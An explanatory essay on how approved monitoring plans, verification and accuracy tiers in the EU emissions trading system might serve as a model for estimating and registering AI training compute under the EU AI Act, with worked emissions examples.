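# Approved monitoring plans and accuracy tiers in EU emissions trading as a model for monitoring AI compute

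## What emissions trading and AI compute rules each ask companies to measure

The EU emissions trading system (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It began in 2005 and applies in the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EU caps total emissions from power and heat generation, heavy industry, aviation and shipping, and lowers the cap every year, by 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027. Within the cap, it issues allowances, each of which gives its holder the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. A company that emits more than its allowances cover must buy more, at auction or from other companies. *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2026), an Irish fact sheet from the Climate Secretariat, explains that a company that cuts its emissions can sell its surplus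 allowances or keep them for later years.

Emissions under the system came to about 1.16 billion tonnes in 2025, 2% less than the year before, according to Silva (2026) in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*. The International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* puts emissions from power plants and factories at around 50% below their 2005 level at the start of 2025.

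In EU emissions trading, a power plant or factory is called an installation, and the company that runs it is the operator. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) puts the number of installations at 8,704 in 2024, alongside 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies. Of the installations, 6,186 (71%) were in category A, which covers those emitting less than 50,000 tonnes a year, and 4,872 of these were classed as installations with low emissions, below 25,000 tonnes. Another 1,951 were in category B, up to 500,000 tonnes, and 567 were in category C, above that. Even if every low-emission site had emitted 25,000 tonnes and every other category A site 50,000, the category would have produced about 188 million of the 1,033 million tonnes that installations reported, or 18%. EU law holds larger emitters to stricter accuracy levels, called tiers, because a small percentage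 error at a category C steelworks can exceed the total emissions of a category A brickworks.

### The yearly cycle

By 30 September each year, an operator must surrender (hand over) allowances equal to its emissions in the previous calendar year. The rest of the annual cycle establishes how many it owes, under rules in the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation (MRR), Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066. *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), a European Commission guidance document for operators, sums up the aim of these rules as "A tonne must be a tonne!" Each tonne emitted should be reported as one tonne and require one allowance.

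The cycle starts with a monitoring plan, in which the operator sets out how it will determine its emissions. The competent authority, the national body that oversees compliance, must approve the plan before the operator relies on it, and a new installation needs this approval before it starts operating. After that, the operator needs the authority's consent to make significant changes to the plan. The Commission's reason is that figures from different years are comparable only if companies cannot switch methods when it suits them.

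For emissions in 2026, the main dates are these:

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2026 | Competent authority | Approves the monitoring plan |
| 1 January to 31 December 2026 | Operator | Monitors emissions by the method in the plan |
| By 31 March 2027 | Verifier | Checks the annual emissions report against the plan |
| By 31 March 2027 | Operator | Submits the verified report to the authority |
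| By 30 June 2027 | Operator | Reports possible improvements to its method, in years when such a report is due |
| By 30 September 2027 | Operator | Surrenders allowances equal to its verified emissions |

National authorities can move the March deadline forward, to 28 February at the earliest.

The operator hires an independent firm as its verifier, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. To counter this, a national accreditation body licenses verifiers and can suspend them. The competent authority also has the final say on the reported figure. It can inspect the site, for instance to check that the meters match those in the plan, and it can correct a figure that a verifier has already approved. If an operator files no report, or one that breaks the rules, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, which leans towards overstating emissions, so the operator gains nothing by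 failing to report.

National authorities vary in how closely they check emissions reports. Of the 27 that gave the European Commission figures for 2024, 25 checked every installation's report for completeness and internal consistency. Germany analysed 27% of reports in detail, France 30% and Sweden 5%, while several smaller countries analysed all of them. Authorities rejected 37 verified reports in total, 30 of them in France. The low total may mean that approved plans settle most questions before companies submit their reports, but France's share suggests that the number of rejections also depends on which authority does the checking.

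### Calculating a tonne

Most operators never measure the gas that leaves their chimneys. They meter the fuel going in and calculate the rest. The European Commission gives the standard formula for burning fuel as:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor × oxidation factor

Activity data here means the energy in the fuel, which the operator calculates by multiplying the quantity burned by the energy released per unit. The emission factor is the CO2 emitted per unit of energy. The oxidation factor corrects for carbon that does not burn, and is close to 1 for most fuels. As a rounded example, a gas boiler that burns 1,000 terajoules of fuel at 56 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule emits 1,000 × 56 = 56,000 tonnes.

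Cement kilns release CO2 from limestone as well as from fuel, so their operators also multiply the amount of raw material or clinker by a separate emission factor. In steelworks and chemical plants, much of the carbon leaves in the product, so operators can use a mass balance, subtracting the carbon in outgoing materials from the carbon in incoming materials and multiplying the difference by 3.664 to convert it to CO2.

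Operators can also measure emissions directly. Instruments in the chimney record the gas's concentration and flow rate every hour, and the operator adds up the hourly emissions over the year. This suits a plant that burns many kinds of waste, because the operator doesn't need to know what was in each load. The MRR requires direct measurement for nitrous oxide. But the method is difficult at sites with many chimneys, and it doesn't work where gas escapes without passing through a duct.

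A reported emissions figure is usually calculated by multiplying several quantities, each with its own error. A competent authority that wants an accurate figure therefore has to consider the meter and the laboratory as well as the total.

### Training compute and what it stands for

AI developers also have an input they can count, the arithmetic used to train a model. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the model does well on its training data. Every adjustment takes a vast amount of arithmetic. A single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, under a stated rule for what counts. It is comparable to litres of fuel burned, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.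 For example, 1,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 116 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten such chips would perform 10^23 FLOP in the same time.

Two training-compute thresholds matter under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, training compute above 10^23 FLOP indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. Its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market, then has documentation duties. The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore that it may pose systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report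 serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The case for counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training is that they give an early indication of how capable a model is likely to be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs went with better prediction of the next word or word fragment. The study also gives practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate the compute of a run while planning it and knows the figure before release, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies could in principle check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a threshold also puts the burden on firms that can afford to comply.

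The link between compute and capability is loose, though, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge even while defending thresholds. Models that predict text better tend to score higher on average across many tasks, but this is a poor guide to performance on any single task, including those that might worry a regulator. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the models that reach a fixed threshold become more capable over time. And much recent progress has come from outside pre-training, the long initial phase of training on text, where the correlation is strongest. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve reasoning, and some models gain further ability by computing for longer when they answer. The study recommended raising the 10^25 threshold to 10^26 because the lower figure would cover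 older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

The threshold is still useful because the Act does not rely on it alone, and the Commission can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk. Compute works as a first filter, which can be less closely linked to risk than the basis for a tax. A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whoever emits it, and the emitter must surrender an allowance for each tonne. A FLOP has no fixed relationship to capability or harm, and a provider pays nothing for each extra one, because the law considers only whether the total crosses the threshold.

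### Carrying the two rules across

Companies calculate the two figures in similar ways. A power plant operator multiplies metered fuel by an emission factor. An AI developer can multiply its number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In both cases, the company that calculates the figure has the most to lose if it is high, and it works mostly from records that only it holds.

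Under EU emissions trading, an operator needs approval for its method before relying on it, and the required precision rises with the size of the installation. An AI provider chooses its own method for estimating compute, and the Commission's guidelines set one error margin, 30%, for models of every size. If the EU adapted the emissions arrangement to compute, a developer would file its estimation method with an authority before training began, most plausibly with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The larger the planned model, the more precise the method would have to be. Here, "registered method" means any method filed in this way, whether or not the authority has to approve it.

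Christoph has already argued for treating compute like carbon in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. He proposes a similar market, with a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs and tradable permits to use it. He argues that a regulator could verify compute use independently, much as it can measure carbon at the smokestack, because data centres already meter, log and bill for compute.

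That last comparison makes both kinds of measurement seem more direct than they are. The EU ETS mostly works without smokestack readings, and a data centre's billing records give hours of chip use, which someone still has to convert into FLOP and assign to a particular model. The analogy still holds if billing records are compared with fuel meter readings, which also need a conversion factor and are what the MRR mainly deals with. Christoph lists "clear monitoring rules" among the things a carbon market needs, but he does not explain what they would be for compute, and his proposal includes neither prior approval of methods nor accuracy tiers.

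There is a case for settling the measurement rules first, whether or not one favors permits. *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers Quebec, Alberta, China and the EU, advises governments to start with mandatory reporting and to price emissions only once they have two or three years of data. Under that approach, governments would need decent estimates of AI compute some years before they opened a compute market.

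On the AI side, the Joint Research Centre study comes closer to a registered method. Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider first notify the authorities when it has settled how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training begins. The notification would give the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected share of peak speed and the basic design of the model. They also want each provider to estimate its compute both from the hardware and from the model's design, so that a large gap between the results would show up. A provider would disclose most of the inputs to its estimate in advance. The study's main recommendations do not require an authority to approve the method, or precision to increase with scale.

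The study also found no standard method for measuring training compute that works across different model designs and ways of training. Emissions regulators do not face this obstacle. When a competent authority reviews a monitoring plan, it compares the plan with the MRR, which lists the permitted methods and the accuracy each must reach. An AI Office official reviewing a registered method would have no such list to check it against until somebody wrote one.

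## The monitoring plan and its approval

An operator surrenders a whole number of allowances each year, although it knows its emissions only to within a few per cent. For example, an operator that measures its emissions at 56,000 tonnes, plus or minus 2%, surrenders 56,000 allowances. In its 2025 guidance, the European Commission gives this as the reason for approving monitoring methods in advance. Because only one figure counts, everyone in the market has an interest in knowing how uncertain it is and in reducing that uncertainty.

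Articles 11 to 16 and Annex I of the MRR, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018, consolidated text of 1 January 2025), set the rules for monitoring plans. The underlying test is in Article 6, which requires an operator to keep its data, assumptions and formulas in a form that lets the verifier and the authority recalculate the emissions themselves.

### What the operator writes down

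Annex I fixes the minimum content. As an illustration, suppose that a food factory has one gas boiler and emits 56,000 tonnes a year, which puts it in category B. Its plan would need roughly these entries:

| Required content | Entry for the factory (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Emission sources and source streams | One boiler, burning natural gas |
| Formula, with a tier for each input | Gas burned × energy per unit × emission factor × oxidation factor |
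| Measuring instruments | One flow meter: its range, stated uncertainty and exact location |
| Source of each factor | Laboratory analysis: the methods, the sampling and the laboratory's name |
| Category and version | Category B; version 3, applicable from 1 January 2026 |
| Procedures | Who reads the meter, who checks the reading, how often staff review the plan |

The list of boilers and fuels has to be detailed enough to show that the operator hasn't missed any emissions or counted any twice. The meter's location matters for the same reason. A meter at the factory gate also records any gas that the factory passes on to a neighbour outside the system, so the operator has to measure that gas and subtract it.

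Article 12 requires the operator to put much of the daily detail into written procedures separate from the plan, which includes only a summary of each one. The summary gives the procedure's title and reference, the post responsible, a short description, where the records are, and any software or technical standard involved. The authority and the verifier can ask for the full text. The Commission's guidance advises operators to name the post and not the person, so that a change of staff doesn't require a change to the plan. An operator can rewrite a procedure without telling anyone, as long as the summary remains true.

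The guidance shows why this matters with the example of a plant that burns many kinds of waste. If each kind counted as a new fuel, the plant would need fresh approval whenever a new one arrived. Instead, the plant writes a procedure for checking deliveries. Staff at the gate report each delivery to a shift manager, who checks it against a list of permitted waste types and against limits on energy content, moisture and particle size. If in doubt, the manager has the plant's laboratory test the load. Waste that fails the check goes into storage until the operator works out its calculation factors, and each November the operator sends the authority a list of such materials. The authority approves the rule for what counts as the same fuel, and the plant applies it to each delivery.

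### The evidence behind the plan

An operator sorts its fuels and materials by size into major, minor and de minimis source streams. It files two supporting documents with the plan, one of which must show that its measurements of each major and minor stream meet the uncertainty limit of the tier named in the plan. De minimis streams are small enough to estimate without a tier.

This evidence can be short. Where a national weights-and-measures authority controls a meter, as it often does for meters that determine a bill, the operator can use the largest error that authority tolerates in service, and the emissions authority does not repeat the work. For other meters, the operator can use the maximum error specified for the instrument in service, provided that it works in the conditions it was built for. Alternatively, the operator can multiply a calibration result by a safety factor, because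 meters perform worse on site than when they are new. An operator without its own meter can rely on the supplier's meter and invoices, but must show that it and the supplier are independent of each other, presumably because a buyer and a seller with opposite interests are unlikely to agree on a wrong quantity.

The other document is a risk assessment. The operator follows the data from the meter to the annual report and assesses at each step how likely an error is and how much it would change the total. For example, a clerk might copy a number into the wrong spreadsheet row, or a paper form might arrive late from another department. The operator then adds controls, such as a search for duplicates or a check by a second person, and reassesses until the remaining risks are low enough. Compulsory controls cover the calibration of instruments, the security of computer systems, the division of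 duties between staff, internal reviews of data, corrections, outsourced work and record-keeping. If an operator has no other control in place, someone who had no part in recording the data must confirm it.

Installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year do not have to send the authority either document, but they must still show the verifier that they meet the tier in their plan. In 2024, only 44% of installations had to submit both documents, but they produced at least 88% of emissions. That minimum assumes that every exempt installation emitted the full 25,000 tonnes.

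### What the authority checks

The authority usually checks that the plan is complete, suits the site and complies with the MRR. It also rules on any claim that a required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. It can reject the plan or ask for improvements. The European Commission's short guide for operators, *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), refers to a checklist that the Commission wrote for authorities and suggests that operators use it too. The Commission's electronic template also shows the tier required for each input once the operator has entered the site's details. Operators and authorities can therefore see most of the requirements before either makes a judgement.

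According to the 2025 guidance, an operator can write the plan for a simple site in a few working days, but a complex site may need several months. The authority then needs a few weeks or months to assess the plan, and the operator needs some weeks to put the approved version into effect. For a plan that applies from January, the Commission recommends a deadline no later than the end of September. These timings are idealised rather than averaged from experience, and they are for the start of a new trading period, when every plan may arrive at once.

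Approval is mostly a judgement on documents, so an authority can approve a good description of a badly run site.

### Changing the plan, and what to do while waiting

Sites change, and an operator must keep its plan in step with them. Article 14 lists the situations in which it must modify the plan:

- a new activity, fuel or material causes emissions that the plan does not cover;
- new instruments or methods make more accurate data available;
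- the operator discovers that its method has produced incorrect data;
- a different method would be more accurate, at a reasonable cost;
- the authority finds that the plan breaks the MRR and asks for a change;
- a verifier has suggested improvements to which the operator has to respond.

The operator must notify the authority of every proposed change to the plan, but only "significant" changes need the authority's approval. The authority can let the operator report the rest together by 31 December. In Article 15, the European Commission lists significant changes, which include adding an emission source or a source stream, switching between calculating emissions and measuring them in the chimney, changing a default factor written into the plan, and adopting a method of sampling, analysis or calibration that directly affects accuracy. The list is open-ended, and the authority makes the final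 decision. An operator in doubt should assume that its change is significant.

A change of tier also counts as significant, even a move to a higher one. A more precise method can raise or lower the reported total, so the rule against switching methods at will has to cover improvements too.

Article 16 sets out which plan an operator uses while it waits for the authority to approve a change. The operator may use the new plan at once if it can reasonably assume that the change is not significant, or if the old plan would leave some emissions out. In case of doubt, it must run the old and new plans in parallel and keep the results of both.

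Suppose the food factory wants to change its method of gas analysis from 1 April. By the end of June the old method gives 14,000 tonnes for the quarter and the new one 13,700. The factory reports 13,700 tonnes if the authority approves the change with effect from 1 April, and 14,000 if it refuses. The factory knows both figures but can't choose between them, so it has little temptation to prefer a method for its result.

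The Commission's guidance is looser than the law on when operators may use a new plan before it is approved. Under the guidance, operators should apply the new plan immediately if they can reasonably expect the authority to approve it as proposed. Article 16 allows this only if the change is probably not significant or the old plan would give incomplete data. The guidance is not binding, so an operator that expects approval for a significant change, and whose old plan still gives complete data, would be safer monitoring under both plans.

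### A new fuel in mid-year

The easiest case is a fuel that the plan does not mention. In July the factory installs a second burner, and by December it has burned 100 terajoules of heating oil. At about 74 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, that emits about 7,400 tonnes (again an illustration). If the factory kept to its approved plan, it would count only gas and report none of the emissions from oil.

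The factory must therefore modify its plan, and the change counts as significant because it adds a source stream. The factory has to notify the authority without undue delay. It can keep the burner running and start measuring before the authority answers, since the old plan would give incomplete data. If it monitors the oil the same way as a comparable fuel already on site, it can be fairly confident of approval.

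If the authority finds the proposal inadequate in, say, October and requires a better meter, the factory can't meter July's oil again. It would probably have to fill the gap from delivery records or with a cautious estimate, so it has good reason to propose a sound method from the start.

### A faulty meter

A meter can be faulty even when the monitoring method is sound. Operators must calibrate and check their instruments regularly and act promptly if one fails. They must then find the cause, decide which data are still valid and correct the rest without underestimating emissions.

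Suppose the factory's gas meter passes its check in March, but in September a technician finds it reading 4% low. The meter recorded 500 terajoules between the two checks. Nobody knows when the drift began, so the cautious assumption is that it began just after the March check. The factory would then have burned 500 ÷ 0.96, or about 521 terajoules, and must add about 1,170 tonnes to its emissions. If it had good evidence that the fault began in August, it could justify a smaller correction.

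If the meter had recorded nothing, the operator would have to fill the gap with substitute data chosen so as not to understate emissions. The operator should already have a written procedure for this. If it has none, it must write one and submit the change to the authority for approval.

Whether an operator must change its plan depends on which meter it buys as a replacement. In an example from the Commission's guidance, an operator can buy a meter for €40,000 that keeps it in the same tier, or one for €70,000 that moves it up a tier. Buying the more expensive meter would be a significant change, and the operator would need approval to state the higher tier in its plan. If it bought the cheaper one, it would probably only have to notify the authority of the new meter, unless the calibration method also changed.

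### Improvement reports

An approved plan does not stay good enough indefinitely. Under Article 69, operators must regularly check whether they could measure better, and submit improvement reports to the authority for approval. A category C installation does so every two years, a category B installation every three and a category A installation every five, in each case by 30 June. The authority can move the date as far as 30 September. (A footnote in the Commission's own 2025 guidance still gives the intervals as one, two and four years, but the main text of that document agrees with the regulation.)

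These reports matter most for operators that don't meet their required tiers. Each operator must explain again why the required tier is still infeasible or too expensive. If it finds that the obstacle has gone, it must propose a change to the plan and a timetable. An operator that can show the obstacle will last may get a longer interval between reports, up to three years for category C and four for category B. Permission to measure less precisely therefore comes up for review, most often at the sites where a given percentage error amounts to the most tonnes.

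An operator must also report to the authority if the verifier finds uncorrected departures from the plan or recommends improvements. The report is due by 30 June of the same year and must explain what the operator has done or will do in response. The operator need not report if it has already solved the problems and sent the authority the resulting changes to the plan. Low-emission sites do not have to report on recommendations, but they must still take them into account.

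### A verified report that turned out too low

None of this guarantees that the final figure is right. The leading case on the consequences of an error is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), about a German sugar refinery. Nordzucker used the refinery's steam generator partly to dry beet pulp, which it sold as animal feed. In 2006 it reported emissions of 40,288 tonnes for 2005, leaving out 2,673 tonnes from the drying. An independent verifier approved the report, and the company surrendered allowances for the reported amount on time.

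The German emissions trading authority then examined the report and found that the company had attributed some of its fuel wrongly, omitting emissions equal to 6.2% of the corrected total. Nordzucker amended its report and surrendered the 2,673 missing allowances in April 2007. In December the authority fined it €106,920, or €40 for each missing tonne, the rate that applied in the first three years of the market. The rate is now €100. Two German courts sided with the company, and the Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required the fine.

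The Court of Justice held that it did not. It accepted that the duty to surrender allowances on time is strict, and that this is the only duty for which EU law itself fixes a penalty. But under the directive, the EU law behind the system, that duty depended only on the emissions in a verified report. National authorities could check afterwards and demand corrections, but they could not impose an automatic fine, because an operator acting in good faith cannot predict what a later check will find.

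Under the judgment, companies can still be penalised for reports that their verifiers approved. Member states must have other penalties for reports that break the technical rules or omit emissions, and the authority has to weigh the operator's conduct, including whether it acted in good faith or fraudulently. The Court of Justice of the European Union thus required companies to pay for every tonne, even after a reporting error, while making punishment depend on fault.

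The Court's reasoning rested on the verified report and not on any approval of the method, so it does not settle how far an approved plan protects an operator. An operator that has followed its plan would presumably find it easier to show good faith. The case does illustrate a kind of dispute that prior approval can bring to light earlier. The difficulty was deciding which fuel belonged to the covered activity, and nothing in the judgment suggests that a meter was wrong. The rules were confusing. A ministry letter of 2004 had told the sugar industry that the drying facilities it needed were outside the system, while boiler houses attached to a refinery were in principle inside it. Under today's Annex I, an operator has to list its sources and fuels in the plan, so an attentive official could have raised the question before any emissions occurred, though an inattentive one would have approved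 the mistake.

### Approval, verification, documentation and preregistration

Several other practices resemble approval of a monitoring plan. They differ in who makes a judgement, and when:

| Practice | Who judges | When | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved monitoring plan | Public authority | Before use, and again at each significant change | Whether the method is complete and precise enough |
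| Verified report | Independent verifier | After the year ends | Whether the figure follows from the plan and contains no error large enough to matter |
| Method documented by the company | Nobody outside, unless an authority asks | No fixed time | Nothing, by default |
| Preregistered study | Usually nobody; a registry dates and stores the plan | Before the researcher sees the data | Nothing, by default |

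If the authority has approved a crude method, a verifier can confirm that the operator applied it faithfully and recommend a better one, but can't replace it. An expert on Canadian carbon pricing, whom Dünnenberger and colleagues interviewed, also observed that by the time a report reaches the verifier, missing or badly captured data cannot be reconstructed. This is the strongest practical argument for examining a method before operators use it. The EU system needs verification as well, because approval can't detect mistakes that operators make afterward.

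Documentation by the company is the weakest of the four. A written method lets an outsider see afterwards what the company did, but the company may have picked that method after comparing the results of several. The way AI providers choose how to estimate training compute is closer to documentation than to approval. The MRR also allows documentation, through written procedures that operators can rewrite on their own, but only for matters that the authority has already seen in summary.

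Preregistration comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers deposit their hypotheses and planned analysis in a public registry before they collect data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and publish only the one that worked. Registries do not usually assess the quality of the plan, and researchers can depart from it if they say so. Some journals go further with "registered reports", in which reviewers assess the design before the study begins, which is much closer to what a competent authority does. Still, a researcher who abandons a registered plan loses some credibility, while an operator that departs from an approved one may face a penalty, and the authority may replace its figure.

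A monitoring plan also runs for years, and by the second year the operator knows roughly what its method yields. A researcher who preregisters a study should not know the results yet, and so cannot choose a method to suit them. The operator could, so the rules on changing the plan have to prevent this. Articles 15 and 16 therefore matter as much as the first approval.

### How approval has worked in practice

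Evidence on this is thin and old. The best account is *Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues, 2015), a study by two consultancies for the Commission. They interviewed competent authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers in the 31 countries then taking part, and looked at the files of about five operators in each. The study covers the 2013/14 cycle, the first under an earlier version of the MRR with very similar provisions on plans.

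In most countries, the authority had approved every plan by the time of the interviews. In several it had not, although the new regulation had applied since January 2013. These authorities knew of the problem and were dealing with it, but in the meantime some operators must have been monitoring without an approved plan under the new rules. More than half of the countries used the Commission's template. Twenty-one did not allow the simplified plans that the regulation permits for straightforward sites, so many authorities were apparently asking small operators for more than the regulation required.

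Authorities also disagreed on what counts as a significant change. Most followed the Commission's list, while several added to it. The time allowed for notifying a change varied greatly. Some authorities were reluctant to accept any temporary departure from a plan, while others accepted one of any length if the operator did not mean it to be permanent. There was more agreement on improvement reports, with 24 countries using the intervals in the regulation.

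Larkin and colleagues found that operators generally did not know how to prepare an uncertainty assessment that met the rules, and often asked the authority for help. The quality of the assessments varied greatly between countries. An authority that helps an operator write its evidence and then approves the plan is partly reviewing its own work, though without that help the evidence may be worse. Larkin and colleagues also found that some departures from the rules came to light only when verifiers recommended improvements to plans, and thought that somebody should have caught these earlier. Non-compliance was more likely where authorities were short of staff. Some authorities hired outside experts to assess difficult plans.

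These findings are counts of countries, not plans. The study's summary doesn't give the share of plans that authorities rejected or returned, or the average time to approval, and there seem to be no recent published figures for either. The 37 rejections in 2024 were of annual reports, not monitoring plans. One expert interviewed by Dünnenberger and colleagues in 2026 believes that successive revisions of the rules have largely removed the differences between countries, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2014 interviews to test this.

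China is a more recent example. In 2022 its environment ministry publicised four cases of false emissions reporting, including one in which a consultancy had advised companies to submit false coal samples and had forged test reports. The government then introduced data quality control plans, in which each company sets out its emitting facilities and accounting methods for the provincial authority to approve. It also raised penalties and tightened municipal, provincial and national reviews. A development specialist told Dünnenberger and colleagues that fraud has since become markedly harder. Because the measures were introduced together, it is impossible to tell how much the approved plans contributed. The specialist thought most errors in the Chinese data were unintentional and came from operators who did not know how to calculate or report their emissions.

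## Accuracy tiers and the cost test

An operator names a tier in its monitoring plan for each input to its emissions calculation, and the authority checks it against the tier the MRR requires. For fuel quantities, a tier is a limit on uncertainty. Article 3(6) of the MRR defines uncertainty as a percentage range around a value that contains 95% of the values the quantity could reasonably take, allowing for both systematic and random errors. If a meter records 100 terajoules of gas with an uncertainty of 2%, the true amount should lie between 98 and 102 terajoules in 19 cases out of 20.

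The European Commission's 2021 guidance on uncertainty distinguishes it from accuracy and precision, two words that people often use in its place. Accuracy is how close a measurement comes to the true value, and precision is how close repeated measurements come to each other. A weighbridge that adds 200 kilograms to every lorry's weight is precise but inaccurate, and recalibrating it usually fixes the error. If its readings scatter evenly around the right weight, it is accurate but imprecise, and its owner can reduce the scatter but never remove it. Uncertainty combines both kinds of error, because an authority that has to rely on the final figure mostly wants to know how wide the range around it is, whatever the cause.

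The 95% confidence level matters when an operator reads a manufacturer's data sheet, because engineers often quote a standard uncertainty instead. This equals one standard deviation and covers only 68% of cases if the errors follow a bell curve. The operator has to multiply it by 1.96 before comparing it with the MRR limit, so a meter with a standard uncertainty of 1% exceeds a limit of ±1.5%.

The guidance gives the example of a category C plant that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year and must determine that quantity to within ±1.5%, or 4,200 tonnes. At about 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coal, that margin is roughly 10,000 tonnes of CO2.

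### Tiers for quantities and for factors

Annex II of the MRR lists the tiers for each kind of activity. These are some of the limits for quantities:

| Quantity | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned (gas, liquid, solid or waste) | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% | ±1.5% |
| Gas burned in a flare | ±17.5% | ±12.5% | ±7.5% | none |
| Raw materials fed into a cement kiln | ±7.5% | ±5% | ±2.5% | none |
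| Cement clinker produced | ±5% | ±2.5% | none | none |
| Carbonate raw materials for glass | ±2.5% | ±1.5% | none | none |

The error a tier allows depends on the activity. Tier 2 allows an error of 12.5% for a flare and 1.5% for a glassmaker's raw materials. The highest tier for a flare allows five times as much error as the highest tier for a boiler, presumably because the flow to a flare is irregular and hard to meter.

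Each limit applies to the whole year's total, so an operator that buys fuel in batches must also consider its stock. It calculates consumption as deliveries, minus anything it moves off site, plus the stock on 1 January, minus the stock on 31 December. If its storage can hold at least 5% of a year's use, the uncertainty assessment has to cover both stock figures.

These can dominate the result. Suppose, as an illustration, that the coal plant weighs its deliveries to within ±0.5% over the year, and estimates a coal heap of 20,000 tonnes to within ±10% at each year end. The deliveries contribute ±1,400 tonnes and each stock estimate ±2,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so the operator combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

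√(1,400² + 2,000² + 2,000²) ≈ 3,160 tonnes, or 1.1% of 280,000

The plant meets tier 4, but most of its uncertainty comes from two surveys of a heap.

Most tiers for the factors that convert fuel into CO2 specify a method rather than a percentage. Under tier 1, the operator takes the emission factor from a table of standard values in the regulation. Tier 2 requires either national values or a value that the operator infers from something easier to measure, such as an oil's density, using a correlation that it redetermines at least once a year. Tier 3 generally requires laboratory analysis of samples. The tiers for energy content follow the same pattern, except that tier 2 includes figures from the supplier's purchasing records. For the oxidation factor, tier 1 means assuming that all the carbon burns, and operators of every size can use it.

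When an operator at tier 3 relies on a correlation, the correlation's uncertainty must not exceed one third of the limit on the fuel quantity. The same fraction can determine how often an operator has to sample a fuel. The fraction is one third because factors with uncertainties that small add very little to the total. If the quantity is uncertain by 1.5%, and the energy content and emission factor by 0.5% each, their product is uncertain by √(1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.7%. If all three were uncertain by 1.5%, the product would be uncertain by 2.6%.

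### How size sets the required tier

The operator first uses its installation's average verified emissions in the previous trading period to place it in category A, B or C, with boundaries at 50,000 and 500,000 tonnes a year. For the current period, 2021 to 2030, that normally means average emissions from 2013 to 2020. The operator leaves out CO2 from sustainable biomass and other fuels that the EU counts as zero-emission. It may not deduct CO2 that it captures and transfers to someone else, so a plant that captures its carbon is still categorised by its emissions before capture.

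The operator then classes its source streams as de minimis, minor or major. Streams are de minimis if together they emit less than 1,000 tonnes a year, or less than 2% of the site's total up to a ceiling of 20,000 tonnes, whichever is greater. They are minor if together they emit less than 5,000 tonnes, or less than 10% up to a ceiling of 100,000. All other streams are major. Because the limits apply to combined emissions, an operator can't escape the rules by splitting a large fuel into many small streams. The ceilings matter at the biggest sites, because 10% of the emissions from a steelworks that emits 5 million tonnes would be 500,000 tonnes, as much as the largest category B plant emits.

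Under Article 26, Category B and C installations must use the highest tier in Annex II for their major and minor streams. Category A installations must use at least the tiers in Annex V, such as tier 2 for the quantity of a gas or liquid fuel. Annex V also sets the minimum tiers for the factors of common commercial fuels, such as gas oil and propane, at sites of any size, because the composition of these fuels varies so little that laboratory tests would add almost nothing. For de minimis streams, the operator can make a conservative estimate unless it can reach a tier without extra effort.

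As an illustration, take a site that emits 200,000 tonnes a year and is therefore in category B. Its ceiling for minor streams is 20,000 tonnes (10%) and its ceiling for de minimis streams is 4,000 (2%). The rules then require:

| Source stream | Tonnes a year | Class | Quantity of fuel | Energy content and emission factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 185,000 | Major | Tier 4 (±1.5%) | Tier 3 (laboratory analysis) |
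| Gas oil | 13,000 | Minor | Tier 4 (±1.5%), with more room for exceptions | Tier 2 (national values or, for energy content, supplier's records) |
| Small stream | 2,000 | De minimis | Conservative estimate | Conservative estimate |

Most sites in the system face a lighter rule. Article 47 lets low-emission installations use tier 1 for every stream without having to show that anything better is infeasible. The next table sets out the limits for five imaginary sites that burn only natural gas:

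| Emissions a year (tonnes) | Limit on the quantity of gas | Limit in tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | ±7.5% | ±1,500 |
| 49,000 | ±5% | ±2,450 |
| 51,000 | ±1.5% | ±765 |
| 500,000 | ±1.5% | ±7,500 |
| 5,000,000 | ±1.5% | ±75,000 |

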